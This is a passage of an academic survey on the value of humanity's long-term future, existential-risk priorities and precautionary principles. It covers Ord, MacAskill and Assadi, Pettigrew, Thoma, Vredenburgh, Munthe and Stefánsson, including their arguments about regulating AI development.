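In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord instead gives a value to each moment of the future. Plotted over time, these values form a curve. The total value of the future is the area under that curve, which equals the average value per year times the number of years. The method works only if it makes sense to add values from different dates. Ord gives later years the same weight as earlier ones.

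The table uses Ord's formulas to show how small changes affect the area for two futures. The first lasts 10,000 years, and its value rises in a straight line from 1 unit a year today to 5 units a year at the end. It is worth 30,000 units in total, but there is a 20 percent chance that a catastrophe will end it almost immediately. The second takes ten times as long to rise to the same level.

| Change | Effect on the curve | Expected gain over 10,000 years | Expected gain over 100,000 years |
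|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival rises from 80% to 81% | Same curve, more likely to happen | 300 | 3,000 |
| Every year becomes 1% better | Stretches upward | 240 | 2,400 |
| Every year becomes 0.01 units better | Shifts upward | 80 | 800 |
| All progress runs 1% faster, end date fixed | Compresses to the left | About 160 | About 1,600 |
| All progress runs 1% faster, end comes sooner too | Compresses to the left and ends earlier | About −240 | About −2,400 |
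| All progress moves a year ahead, end date fixed | Shifts to the left | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| All progress moves a year ahead, end comes a year sooner | Shifts to the left and ends earlier | −0.8 | −0.8 |

A one-year advance is worth the same however long the future lasts, while the other changes matter ten times as much in the longer future. Ord estimates that if humanity could last a million years, a one-year advance would be roughly as valuable as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving present dangers. He thinks the improvement in survival would be much easier to achieve.

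Whether advancing progress is good depends on what ends humanity's future. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for the research organization Forethought, Ord considers advancing progress by a year in two cases. If the sun or an asteroid sets the end date, humanity skips a year at today's level of progress and gains one at the final level. If progress causes the end, for example through an invention that destroys its makers, the end also comes a year sooner and humanity loses a year. We cannot tell from the long record of progress improving people's lives which case we are in.

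These figures leave out any effect on risk along the way, which could easily be larger. Suppose moving a year ahead also lets the world skip one year of a 0.1 percent state risk, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument for faster growth. In the 10,000-year example, that would add about 24 units, far more than the 0.8 units lost by ending a year sooner. Ord allows for this possibility, but the argument for progress would then depend on progress making the world safer.

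The value of a lasting improvement depends on whether it would have happened later anyway. If someone else would have made every year 1 percent better starting 50 years from now, making the same improvement today gains only about 0.4 units instead of 240. Ord thinks many proposed improvements face this problem. The changes most likely to avoid it are those made just before something becomes permanent, such as improving humanity's values before they become fixed. Preventing an existential catastrophe avoids the problem more easily, because such a catastrophe is irreversible by definition.

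### Whether futures fall into two groups

Ord's framework does not automatically prioritize safety. Raising the chance of survival by 1 percent of its current level is worth the same as making every later year 1 percent better. In a comment on Ord's chapter, *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that humanity will probably either die out fairly soon or last for billions of years, while the average quality of its future could be anywhere between the worst and the best possible.

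MacAskill and his coauthor Assadi develop this into a case against maxipok in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They split the expected gain from an action into two parts:

(P′ − P) × K + P′ × (K′ − K)

Here P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K is the average value of the futures that avoid it. P′ and K′ are the same quantities after the action. The first part is the gain from safety, and the second is the gain from better surviving futures.

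In the main example, advanced bioweapons would let small terrorist groups kill everyone. A strong world government would cut this century's extinction risk from 1 percent to zero, but it would also entrench authoritarian control and make civilization 5 percent less valuable forever. If a surviving civilization without this government would be worth 100 units, creating the government gains 1 unit through safety and loses 5 through lower quality. Someone following maxipok would still create it because it reduces extinction risk.

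The answer depends on how long the danger would last. If the 1 percent risk returned in each of the next ten centuries, humanity's chance of surviving all ten without the government would be about 90 percent. Giving up 5 percent of the future's value to remove the danger would then be worthwhile.

Maxipok would be nearly right if almost all futures were either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and nobody could bring about anything in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. They quote Bostrom's own remark that the concept of existential risk is less useful if plausible futures vary continuously in quality.

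One argument for Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilization would gradually become nearly as good as possible. Wealth might help, because people who have satisfied their own wants could spend the rest of their resources on doing good, even if they care about it only a little. MacAskill and Assadi reply that a permanent dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it. People can also have unlimited desires for other things, such as being richer than everyone else or building temples to their god.

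Dichotomy might also hold if value had an upper limit that most surviving civilizations would almost reach. A peaceful, happy world of a hundred billion people seems to have a large share of the value of the best possible future. But the limit would also have to be far above the value of the present world. There seems to be no similar limit on how bad suffering can be, since a hellish future with ten times as many victims is plausibly about ten times as bad. Making terrible futures less terrible could then be extremely valuable, and humanity's survival could even have negative expected value.

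The best use of resources may also be over a thousand times better than most others, which would make any future without it look almost worthless. The evidence from human experience is mixed. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the perceived strength of light, sound and weight rises roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasure may behave similarly. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic.

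Even if there is such a best use, different groups may divide the future's resources among themselves. If the groups pursuing the best use control 30 percent, the future will have about 30 percent of the maximum value. Raising their share to 31 percent would make the future better without preventing any catastrophe. This seems the most damaging objection to Dichotomy, because it requires only that power stays divided.

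Maxipok could still be true without Dichotomy if every change short of catastrophe eventually faded. MacAskill and Assadi reply that advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself and checking the copies for changes, and that groups that settle distant star systems might be able to defend them forever. They judge that permanent "lock-in" of some kind is at least as likely this century as extinction. Even a dictator who at first secured only ten years in power might use that time to hold on until the necessary technology arrived. Because these judgments concern technologies that do not yet exist, they are better evidence that lasting effects are possible than that they are likely.

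The best defense of maxipok combines Ord's point that permanent improvements are rare with Bostrom's point that people may not recognize a good one. If a plan to make the future 1 percent better had a one in a hundred chance of succeeding and otherwise achieved nothing, it would be worth about as much as a 0.01 percent proportional increase in the chance of survival. This supports maxipok as a rule of thumb, which is all that Bostrom claims for it. The defense does not help when a safety measure would itself do permanent damage, as in the world-government example. MacAskill and Assadi would broaden the goal to include any decision that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 percent.

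### Disasters that kill many but not all

A disaster that kills most people lowers the curve for a time, but it may do more harm by making later dangers worse. Bostrom expects civilization to rebuild eventually, even after a complete collapse, unless something prevents it. Until then, the survivors would face other hazards with fewer resources and weaker institutions. The review *Extinction of the human species* finds it unclear whether nuclear war, pandemics or environmental damage could kill everyone. It argues that a civilization that avoids these disasters, or deals with them well, will be better placed to meet any threat that could cause extinction.

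Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the path to extinction into three stages, each with its own defense:

- **Prevention** keeps a catastrophe from starting.
- **Response** keeps it from reaching a global scale.
- **Resilience** keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone.

Suppose a dangerous pathogen has a 10 percent chance of emerging this century. If it emerges, it has a 20 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe, and such a catastrophe has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. The risk of extinction is the product of the three, or 0.1 percent. As the reference entry *Defense in depth* points out, halving the chance of failure at any stage halves the total. But taking one percentage point off the chance of failure reduces extinction risk by a tenth at the prevention stage, a twentieth at the response stage and a fifth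 at the resilience stage.

If a catastrophe makes later extinction more likely, even halving the chance of failure is no longer equally valuable at every stage. In this example, a global catastrophe has a 2 percent chance of happening and usually leaves survivors. Suppose it also gives survivors an extra 10 percent chance of dying out later. Total extinction risk is then 0.29 percent, mostly from catastrophes that people initially survive. Halving the chance of failure in prevention or response reduces that risk by 0.145 percentage points. Halving the chance that the catastrophe kills everyone reduces it by only 0.045 percentage points, unless the same measures also help survivors recover.

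Building resilience to every hazard at once is also hard. *No Place to Hide?* (2026), a study of regional resilience, found no place on Earth resilient to every kind of global catastrophe. It rates Australia as resilient to the widest range, but even Australia would depend on continued trade and international cooperation. Protection against the immediate effects of a catastrophe can conflict with protection against its long-term consequences.

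### Caution about whole trajectories

These defenses are meant to prevent extinction, but a long future full of suffering could be far worse. For longtermists, who give priority to improving the far future, this possibility can reverse the advice of a cautious decision rule, as Pettigrew (2022) shows in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*

Pettigrew uses a rule, developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. In his version, the best outcome gets a weight equal to its probability raised to the power k. The worst outcome gets a weight of 1 minus the kth power of the probability of avoiding it. If k is 1, the rule maximizes expected value. If k is 1.5, a 50 percent chance of gaining 100 units is worth about the same as a certain 35.

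The table gives his illustrative values and probabilities, along with the weights when k is 1.5. One unit of value is a year of extremely happy life for one person.

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 32 million |
| Middling | 10^11 | About 99% | About 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | About 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 6.7 million |

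The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, so reducing extinction risk raises expected value. Under the cautious rule, however, the miserable future has nearly five times as much weight as the happy one. Making extinction more likely reduces the chance of both, which is an improvement under that rule. With these figures, the recommendation switches when k is about 1.4.

Pettigrew argues that the conclusion may apply even to people who are not cautious. In his example, a leader roped to a group of hikers must choose between turning back and risking serious injury to reach a summit. Five of the eight would accept the risk and three would not. He thinks the leader should turn back, which suggests giving extra weight to cautious people when a choice could seriously harm others. He does not recommend hastening extinction and is unsure whether the argument counts against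 longtermists' ethical assumptions or shows something else.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, think that a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent explains the hiking case better. This duty would let a doctor perform a risky but beneficial operation on a consenting patient, even without knowing how cautious the patient was. Future people raise a further problem, because present choices affect who will exist and how they will feel about risk. If either of two choices would create people whose attitudes favored the other, following their attitudes would make both choices wrong.

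They also object, more practically, that even a very cautious person should try to prevent miserable futures directly, for example by reducing the risk of permanent totalitarianism. Pettigrew's figures support this. Raising the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000 lowers the probability of the miserable future by about one in a trillion, because nearly all of the added probability comes from middling futures. A project that made the miserable future 1 percent less likely would lower its probability about a thousand times as much, without making good futures less likely. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that realistic attempts to hasten extinction would probably involve violence and could make a miserable future more likely.

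They also show that the cautious rule can have strange implications for waiting. Suppose there are two planets, and any civilization has a 70 percent chance of becoming a utopia worth 100 units and a 30 percent chance of becoming a dystopia worth −100. The result would be the same on both planets. If k is 2, this gamble on one planet is worth −2 under the rule, slightly worse than extinction, which is worth zero. People on the first planet who follow the rule will therefore choose extinction, either now or later. If they wait, there is a 50 percent chance that they will become able to prevent civilization on the second planet too.

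Going extinct now leaves only the gamble on the second planet, worth −2. Waiting gives a 15 percent chance of a dystopia there, a 50 percent chance of no civilization and a 35 percent chance of a utopia. Under the rule, waiting is worth −15.5, so they would rather go extinct now, even though waiting might let them prevent a gamble they consider unacceptable. Waiting is worth less because the possibility of an empty second planet lowers the weight on utopia from 0.49 to about 0.12, but the weight on dystopia only from 0.51 to about 0.28.

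If they could wait and commit never to interfere with the second planet, the plan would still be worth −2. But once they could reach the planet, they would reevaluate the remaining gamble, find it worse than extinction and prevent civilization there. People who followed the rule would therefore reject the plan as a whole but approve its final step when the time came.

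## Arguments about precaution when risk builds up over many choices

Precautionary principles can permit every step of a course of action that they would forbid as a whole, which is the opposite of how the cautious rule fails in the two-planet example. How easily a principle fails in this way depends on its wording.

### The parts of a precautionary principle

The precautionary principle has no universally accepted definition, as the OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* notes. Most versions combine a harm, some uncertainty about it and an action to take, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. To apply a version, a decision-maker needs to know how severe and how likely the harm must be, how much scientific doubt is acceptable and what remedy the rule calls for.

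Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) covers all four, some of them loosely. It doesn't specify how probable the "threats" must be to call for action, or how much a state must spend on the "cost-effective measures" it prescribes.

The table compares the Rio wording with the Wingspread statement, a version by the philosopher David Resnik, and a much stricter one that Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) proposed in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*.

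| Version | Severity | Likelihood | Uncertainty | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible damage | A threat | Does not excuse delay | Cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread | Harm to health or the environment | A threat | Cause and effect need not be fully established | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on proponents |
| Resnik | Serious harm | A plausible threat, even if very improbable | Scientific arguments can stand in for probabilities | Reasonable measures |
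| Taleb and colleagues | Severe and widespread harm, above all irreversible ruin | Any suspected risk | Proponents must show near-certain safety | Do not take the action |

Even people who agree on the facts can disagree about which option is the cautious one. The Encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying and nobody knows why. Adding iron acetate would harm animals that drink the water, and it might save the lake, be unnecessary or be useless. Suppose the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5. The worst result of adding the chemical is −17 and the worst result of doing nothing is −12, so doing nothing is the maximin choice.

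Under another rule, minimax regret, adding the chemical is the better choice. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice in hindsight is smallest. Adding the chemical needlessly would be 5 units worse than doing nothing, but failing to add it when it would have saved the lake would be 7 units worse than adding it. Hansson prefers maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case. Supporters of minimax regret like that it gives weight to missed benefits.

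Some versions of the precautionary principle govern beliefs instead of actions. The philosopher Hans Jonas, for example, proposed giving pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones. Critics think this would distort people's beliefs in the long run. It also wouldn't help much with very small risks, since doubling an estimate of 0.1 percent still leaves it far below a threshold of 1 percent.

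### A hundred small risks

Suppose a rule forbids any choice with at least a 1 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Over the years, a government considers a hundred successive versions of a technology, and each approval adds an independent risk of 0.1 percent. The rule permits every approval, although together they carry a 9.5 percent chance of catastrophe.

If the rule applied to the approvals as a group, it would allow only ten. Ten carry a total risk of 0.996 percent and eleven carry 1.09 percent, although the eleventh approval is no more dangerous than the first.

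A limit on the risk of each single choice also gives people a reason to split a project into stages. A project with a 5 percent chance of catastrophe would exceed the limit, but if it were split into six successive stages with a risk of about 0.85 percent each, every stage would pass and the total risk would still be 5 percent.

The hundred approvals may be justified even if their total risk is high. If each also removed 0.2 percentage points of risk from some other source, the series would make humanity safer.

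### Why precaution has to work over time

In *Time for Caution*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022) bases a general argument about precautionary principles on this problem. Thoma doubts that these principles are good at stopping people from putting off action against certain risks, though much of their appeal is that they seem to do this, especially for risks that are hard to quantify.

Her argument starts from the premise that a precautionary principle applies only when the possible harm passes some thresholds of severity and likelihood. Risks that pass both thresholds typically accumulate over time, so a rule applied only to the present act will often forbid nothing. To give the verdicts its supporters want, a precautionary principle must therefore be "diachronic", meaning it constrains a person's or government's choices over time.

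A diachronic principle has to specify more than the usual formulations do. In the approvals example, someone would have to decide which approvals to count together, when to start counting, and how a limit on the total applies to an official deciding the current application. The Rio wording gives no guidance on these questions.

Thoma then argues that even a principle with the right structure invites delay, partly because its threshold will be vague. Suppose everyone agrees that a total risk below 0.5 percent is acceptable and that one above 2 percent is not. The first five approvals stay just under 0.5 percent, and the twenty-first takes the total past 2 percent. For each approval in between, supporters can truthfully say that it will not clearly break the rule. The upper boundary is almost as vague, since few people would accept 1.98 percent and reject 2.08 percent. An official who accepts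 this reasoning every time will never see a need to stop.

The other reason is that people tend to ignore risks they have already survived. Suppose the government plans ten approvals at a time. After surviving the first ten, it plans ten more. If it ignores the earlier danger, it counts only the new plan's risk of 0.996 percent, and the plan passes. Ten such plans cover all hundred approvals, and their combined risk, measured from the start, is 9.5 percent.

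It may be rational to ignore past risks. A danger that has passed can no longer hurt anyone, and choices are usually best judged by what they can still affect. Two governments might face identical futures and be considering the same approval, though one has already made ten such approvals and the other none. A rule that counts past risks would stop only the first government, even though approval would be equally dangerous for both.

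A past choice can leave a danger that is still present, such as a chemical in the water supply that may do its damage decades later. A government that considers only future harm would still include that danger in a forecast. But suppose earlier approvals have left a 1.5 percent risk that nobody can now remove. A 1 percent limit on total risk would then rule out both approving and refusing the next proposal, because the total is above the limit either way. The government could limit only the risk that the next approval adds, but that is the same as the single-choice rule.

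These problems come from using a threshold. Someone who maximizes expected value and thinks the benefit of each approval outweighs its 0.1 percent risk will usually reach the same verdict on all hundred together, because the benefits accumulate along with the risks. Supporters of precaution can reply that they wanted a threshold because the probabilities and values are too uncertain for such calculations. That reply has some force, but a diachronic principle also needs an estimate of total risk, which is hardest to make when the individual risks are hard to quantify.

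### Treating every risk of ruin as inevitable

Taleb and colleagues would allow no small risks, at least where the harm would be global and irreversible, so they do not need to work out how much such risks add up to. Even a tiny risk of ruin becomes a near certainty if people keep taking it. At one chance in ten thousand each time, the probability of ruin passes 50 percent after about 6,900 exposures and 99 percent after about 46,000. If it is reasonable to take such a risk once, it seems just as reasonable to take it again. They conclude that society should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

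This would remove both of Thoma's reasons for delay, since there would be no vague amount of acceptable risk and no need to remember past risks. But people may not keep taking the risk forever, and a hundred exposures with a risk of one in ten thousand each add up to only about 1 percent.

Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is infinitely bad because its effects last forever, so no finite benefit could justify even a small chance of it. Bostrom's objection to maximin applies here too, since refusing a technology can also carry a risk of ruin, for example from a pandemic that the technology would have stopped. If both options have infinite expected harm, comparing their expected harms does not show which is better.

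They answer part of this objection by treating some risks as practically zero. The Earth has survived an enormous number of natural variations over three billion years, so people need not fear that ordinary natural events will cause ruin. This argument supports leaving nature alone, but it helps much less with choosing between a new technology and a world that already contains nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens.

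The policies this principle supports therefore depend on which dangers count as ruinous. Taleb and colleagues want severe limits on genetically modified organisms because they think the harm could spread worldwide. They consider the possible harm from nuclear energy comparatively limited and better understood. Someone who accepted the same principle but classified these technologies differently could reach the opposite policies.

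### Precaution as a route to an AI ban

Some people hope that precaution will lead governments to restrict dangerous AI before scientists agree on how dangerous it is. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law article, argues that international law already obliges states to regulate the threat AI poses to human existence. It distinguishes established risks, risks whose likelihood is unclear, and threats whose existence scientists dispute. It places existential risk from AI in the last group and argues that the precautionary principle applies there too, and that the right to life then requires states to act.

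The legal basis for the precautionary principle is contested. The article cites a 2006 World Trade Organization panel report, which found that the principle's status in general international law was still under debate, and a scholar who thinks the principle applies only to the environment. The article also covers AI development as a whole, while an official may have to decide about a single system that adds very little to the total danger.

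Vredenburgh uses Thoma's argument to explain why this difference matters. A precautionary principle does not determine which set of choices a decision-maker should apply it to. If it is applied to one new AI system, the added risk is very small and the benefits to medicine, public services or the economy may be large, so Vredenburgh thinks the principle would probably require development to go ahead. If it is applied to every decision to develop and use advanced AI, it would probably recommend caution.

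A rule that requires caution above a threshold doesn't require anything below it, so the case for developing the single system would have to come from some other rule, such as cost-benefit analysis. Vredenburgh's practical conclusion still holds, because a government that applied precaution to one system at a time would have no precautionary reason to stop.

She points out that the problem can arise with abrupt catastrophes as well as with accumulative risk, in which many uses of AI gradually weaken society. Many small contributions can lead to an abrupt catastrophe if each slightly more advanced system makes it slightly more likely. A decision-maker also cannot look for an option that is best on every scope, because different scopes favor different options. She expects culture and politics to determine how far ahead people look, and the response to climate change makes her pessimistic that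 politicians will choose a scope wide enough to support a ban.

The narrow scope lets developers escape the rule by splitting a project, and it permits total risks that the rule's supporters would reject. These defects are good reasons to prefer a wider scope, so the choice need not be arbitrary, but they don't show how wide the scope should be. An activity with a one-in-a-million risk each year reaches a total risk of about 1 percent in 10,000 years, so a wide enough scope would forbid almost anything. Vredenburgh's objection is strongest when read as a challenge to justify stopping at some point between these extremes.

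If precaution fails, the remaining hope may be that a serious accident turns opinion against AI. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is more likely than careful reflection to produce a ban. Vredenburgh worries that a regulator might deliberately keep safety rules weak to bring about an accident, which would use the victims as a mere means to protect others. The accident would also have to be bad enough to cause a ban but not bad enough to threaten humanity, and whether such an accident happens by itself depends a good deal on luck.

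### The reply from later choices and rising risk

Cappelen and colleagues accept much of Vredenburgh's argument as a description of politics, and add the problem of international coordination. They expect that if Europe banned AI development, the United States and China would continue, so the ban would do little to reduce total harm. But they think an ideal application of the precautionary principle would require a ban at some point, for two reasons.

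One argument for precaution relies on "sophisticated choice", which means taking into account how today's decision will affect later ones. Each year of AI development embeds the technology more deeply in society and makes further development more likely. A decision-maker should therefore include some of the danger from that further development when judging this year's choice.

Suppose approving one system carries a direct risk of 0.1 percent, and a hundred further approvals with a combined risk of 9.5 percent might follow. If the first approval raises the chance of that series from 20 to 50 percent, it adds about 3 percentage points of risk in total, well above a 1 percent threshold. If it only raises the chance from 90 to 91 percent, it adds about 0.2 points. One country in a race may well be in the second situation, so the coordination problem can weaken the ideal argument as well as the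 political one.

Considering future approvals also partly answers Thoma's worry about past risks. A government that expects to make all hundred approvals faces a 9.5 percent risk at the start. After surviving fifty, it still faces a 4.9 percent risk from the remaining fifty. It therefore has a reason to stop at either point without counting past risks.

But a government that expects to stop soon can use the same reasoning to excuse the next step. A plan to make five approvals and then stop has a risk of only 0.5 percent. If all hundred approvals would follow should the plan fail, the government would need to be at least 94 percent sure of keeping to the plan for its overall risk to stay below 1 percent. Officials who overestimate their successors' restraint will approve the first five, and their successors can make the same mistake about the next five.

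Cappelen and colleagues' other reason is that every year of AI development raises the risk a little, so at some point the risk must exceed the level the principle allows. They call this point a trigger. Whether a trigger must exist depends on what the principle measures.

Suppose AI development carries a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe in its first year, and the annual risk rises by 0.01 percentage points each year. A rule that forbids development when the annual risk reaches 1 percent will apply in year 91. By then, the chance that the catastrophe has already happened is 39 percent. A rule that forbids development when the total risk since the first year reaches 1 percent will apply in the eighth year. If the annual risk instead levelled off at 0.9 percent, the annual rule would never apply.

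The argument about triggers therefore works best if the principle already covers accumulated risk. The argument then supports Thoma's claim that precaution must apply over time, but it doesn't solve the difficulties she finds with such a principle. Cappelen and colleagues concede that it may be hard in practice to tell when the risk has reached the trigger. If each approval might carry a risk of either 0.01 or 1 percent, the total could reach 1 percent at the first approval or not until the 101st.

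Better measurement would narrow that range but would not make a vague threshold precise. Even officials who knew that total risk had risen from 0.996 to 1.09 percent might not agree that anything important had changed. Cappelen and colleagues show that an ideal precautionary principle can rule out a long series of small risks. Thoma questions whether the principle can guide the people who have to end the series, and Cappelen and colleagues' reply leaves most of that concern unresolved.

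### The price of precaution

The costs of precaution also accumulate, as in Martin and Pindyck's model, so a rule for a whole course of action must limit the cost of precaution.

Munthe (2019), in *The Black Hole Challenge*, argues that existential risks make such a limit unusually hard to justify. Decision-makers nearly always lack some relevant knowledge and must decide how much time and money to spend on finding out more. With ordinary risks, making a decision eventually becomes more important than investigating further. But if the possible harm is the loss of everything valuable, further investigation always seems more important, so each existential risk can absorb all available resources, like a black hole.

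The "price of precaution" is what society gives up for safety. It includes the direct cost of investigation, any new risks the investigation creates, and the benefits people lose while they wait. In Munthe's example, delaying a new crop to study its ecological effects means using more pesticide or fertilizer in the meantime. The philosopher Daniel Steel requires precautionary measures to achieve their aim while giving up as little as possible. Munthe objects that this does not determine how much safety to aim for, and that even the most efficient way to pursue an unlimited goal could require giving up everything.

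Munthe compares the problem to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to live religiously. The mathematician Olle Häggström has replied that the probabilities behind existential risks are better supported than those behind religious doctrines, and that most advocates want only moderate spending. Munthe thinks any probability cutoff would be arbitrary. He also asks how anyone can justify moderate spending after arguing that the size of the harm makes even remote possibilities urgent.

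Munthe's challenge is strongest if the harm is infinite or has no upper limit. If the loss is finite, further spending can stop being worthwhile. Suppose extinction would be as bad as losing a million years of world output, and another study would lower its probability by one in ten million. The study would be worth at most a tenth of a year's output, and later studies would be worth less if they found less. That is still an enormous sum, and the estimates behind it might be little more than guesses, so assuming a finite loss weakens the challenge but doesn't remove it.

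One of Munthe's two ways to set a limit is to look for an option that is "good enough". He imagines ten options for a new technology, ranging from immediate use to permanent rejection, with increasing investigation in between. If the sixth option is good enough, choosing any of the first five would be irresponsible, and the last four would require more sacrifice than the added safety could easily justify.

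The hard part is deciding what counts as good enough. Munthe prefers an absolute standard and rejects the idea that the answer is always a compromise among the available options. If everyone already lived to 300, for example, hardly any added risk would be worth taking for a chance of living to 400. With an existential risk, the possible loss is so large that any compromise would tend towards spending everything to avoid it. Under an absolute standard, society would not have to give up clean drinking water or work on antibiotic resistance to pay for a remote possibility of escaping to other stars. But Munthe has not worked out what the standard would be.

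The other answer is to fix in advance the points at which a precautionary project will end. Munthe thinks people are more willing to begin an ambitious project if it has a definite plan, and reluctant to close one that has no agreed end. He presents no studies of these tendencies and relies on readers to recognize them from experience. Because the purpose is practical, the stopping points can be somewhat arbitrary as long as they work reasonably well. He considers this approach slightly more promising than the search for a good-enough option.

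Munthe's stopping points limit spending on safety, but a government could also use stopping points to limit danger, by deciding in advance to grant no more than ten approvals. A definite number would help with Thoma's problem of vague thresholds. It would not make the eleventh approval look any worse, however, so the government would also need a way to stop its successors from changing the number.

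### What a rule for a whole course of action must specify

A limit on total risk has to specify whose choices it covers. If ten countries each allow themselves a separate 1 percent, their combined risk can reach 9.6 percent. A shared limit avoids this, but the countries then need to agree on how to divide it and how to check on each other.

Dividing the limit among choices is difficult even for one country. If it approves applications in the order they arrive, the first ten, with a risk of 0.1 percent each, will use up the limit, and the rule will block the next ninety however valuable they are. If it divides the limit equally among all hundred, each may carry a risk of only about 0.01 percent, so none qualifies. Favoring the applications with the most benefit for their risk seems more sensible, but it requires the estimates of costs and benefits that many supporters of precaution distrust.

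The rule must also specify whether past risks count toward the limit. If they don't, the country can start again with another 1 percent allowance after every ten approvals. Counting them means officials will sometimes have to refuse an attractive proposal because of dangers that everyone has already survived. Officials can defend this as part of a policy, because a government choosing a rule at the start would have reason to count every risk it was going to run, since otherwise the rule would not limit the total.

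Officials need a precise point at which they must act, even if it is somewhat arbitrary, and it must come early enough to be useful. If five more approvals will go through while a program is being ended, officials must order the stop after the fifth approval to keep the total to ten. They also need a way to compare the risk of going ahead with the risk of refusing, and a limit on what the precautions may cost.

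Finally, the rule must specify the period its limit covers. Even with a limit of 1 percent per century, a society that used all of it every century would have only about a 37 percent chance of surviving a hundred centuries. If the limit halved every century, total risk over all time would stay just under 2 percent, but people in each century would have to keep to half the risk their predecessors were allowed.

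## Logical results on judging choices singly or together

Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, argues that more precise wording would not stop precautionary principles from mishandling long runs of choices. He considers people who want to be cautious about catastrophe but would still accept a small increase in risk for a large enough benefit. They can allow such increases by ignoring either small differences in the chance of catastrophe or chances below a fixed threshold. He proves that each approach conflicts with a condition that he thinks any good rule for choosing policies should meet.

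### When a rule ignores small differences

The philosopher Martin Peterson formalized this approach in a 2006 paper arguing that the precautionary principle is incoherent. His version applies when two options could lead to equally bad catastrophes and neither catastrophe is negligibly unlikely. If one option is sufficiently more likely than the other to cause a catastrophe, a planner should prefer the safer option.

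Suppose a planner must prefer the safer of two policies whenever their chances of causing a catastrophe differ by at least one percentage point. Policies A, B, C and D have a 1.0, 1.4, 1.8 and 2.2 percent chance of causing the same catastrophe. Each policy after A would make people enough richer than the previous one to justify the extra 0.4 percentage points of risk, so the planner prefers B to A, C to B and D to C. But D is 1.2 percentage points riskier than A, so the planner must prefer A to D, however rich D would make people.

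These preferences are cyclic, so they violate transitivity, the requirement that anyone who prefers D to C, C to B and B to A also prefers D to A. One common argument for transitivity is that people who violate it can lose money and get nothing in return. This planner would pay a small fee for each move from A to B to C to D, and then another to return to A.

The proof's main assumption is that ordinary benefits can sometimes make up for a small increase in the chance of catastrophe. Stefánsson thinks most defenders of precaution accept this, since they don't want to be absolutists. He gives the example of AI research, which most people support for benefits such as safer roads and better medical diagnosis, even if they know scholars have warned of catastrophic risks. The proof requires such a trade-off to be available repeatedly as the risk rises.

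The increases also must not shrink too fast. If the planner would accept an extra 0.4 points, then 0.2, then 0.1 and so on, the total increase would never reach one point and the circle would never close. Stefánsson's formal framework rules this out by treating each increase as at least one more way for the catastrophe to happen and assuming that enough additional ways would make the difference sufficient.

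The proof requires only that the planner can judge which outcomes are more likely than others, not exactly how likely each one is, so the numbers above are only an illustration. The proof therefore does not cover complete ignorance, where nobody can make even that comparison, though Stefánsson believes people are almost never in that position.

### When a rule has a fixed threshold

A threshold avoids the circle. If the limit is 1.5 percent, the planner can prefer B to A and then stop, because C and D are above the limit. But when every option is above the limit, the rule gives no reason to prefer a 2 percent risk to a 40 percent risk. This is a serious gap for anyone who thinks existential risk is already high.

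Stefánsson's second proof shows that a threshold can also make a planner approve every part of a plan and reject the whole. Suppose the limit is 1 percent and the economy has four sectors. Under strict safety rules, each sector has a 0.2 percent chance of causing an environmental catastrophe. Looser rules would raise that to 0.3 percent and make the sector more productive. A planner who judges one sector at a time will loosen the rules in all four. But the risk for the whole economy is about 0.8 percent under strict rules and 1.2 percent under loose ones, so the same planner must keep the strict rules when judging all four sectors together.

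If one plan is at least as good as another in every part, it should be at least as good overall. This is the condition that fails here. Someone who would rather live in Boston than in Miami in every season, for example, should prefer living in Boston all year. The condition is unreasonable when the parts affect one another. A person might prefer a few drinks to none on each evening, yet prefer never drinking to drinking every evening. Stefánsson therefore applies the condition only where combining the parts leaves the relative likelihood and value of their outcomes unchanged. The conflict arises even then, so it doesn't depend on one sector making another more dangerous.

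It also doesn't arise from every way of dividing a problem. If a plan has a 0.8 percent chance of causing catastrophe in a wet year and a 0.9 percent chance in a dry year, its overall risk must be between those figures, because dividing a plan by what might happen averages the risks. The risks add up when the plan is instead divided by what the planner does.

Stefánsson argues that this result creates a practical problem. If an official who decides which chemicals farmers may use judges each one when someone applies for approval, every decision may respect the threshold while the permitted chemicals as a group exceed it. To be sure of avoiding this, the official would have to consider together every chemical for which anyone might ever seek approval, which is clearly not feasible. Ignoring small differences doesn't help, since two chemicals that each add 0.6 points of risk would pass a one-point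 test separately and fail it together.

Stefánsson allows that defenders of precaution might accept this drawback, because approving the parts and rejecting the whole is less clearly irrational than having circular preferences. Part of the drawback also comes from wanting certainty. An official who kept a running total of approved risk would not need to forecast later applications, though early applications might use up the limit.

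### Objections to the proofs

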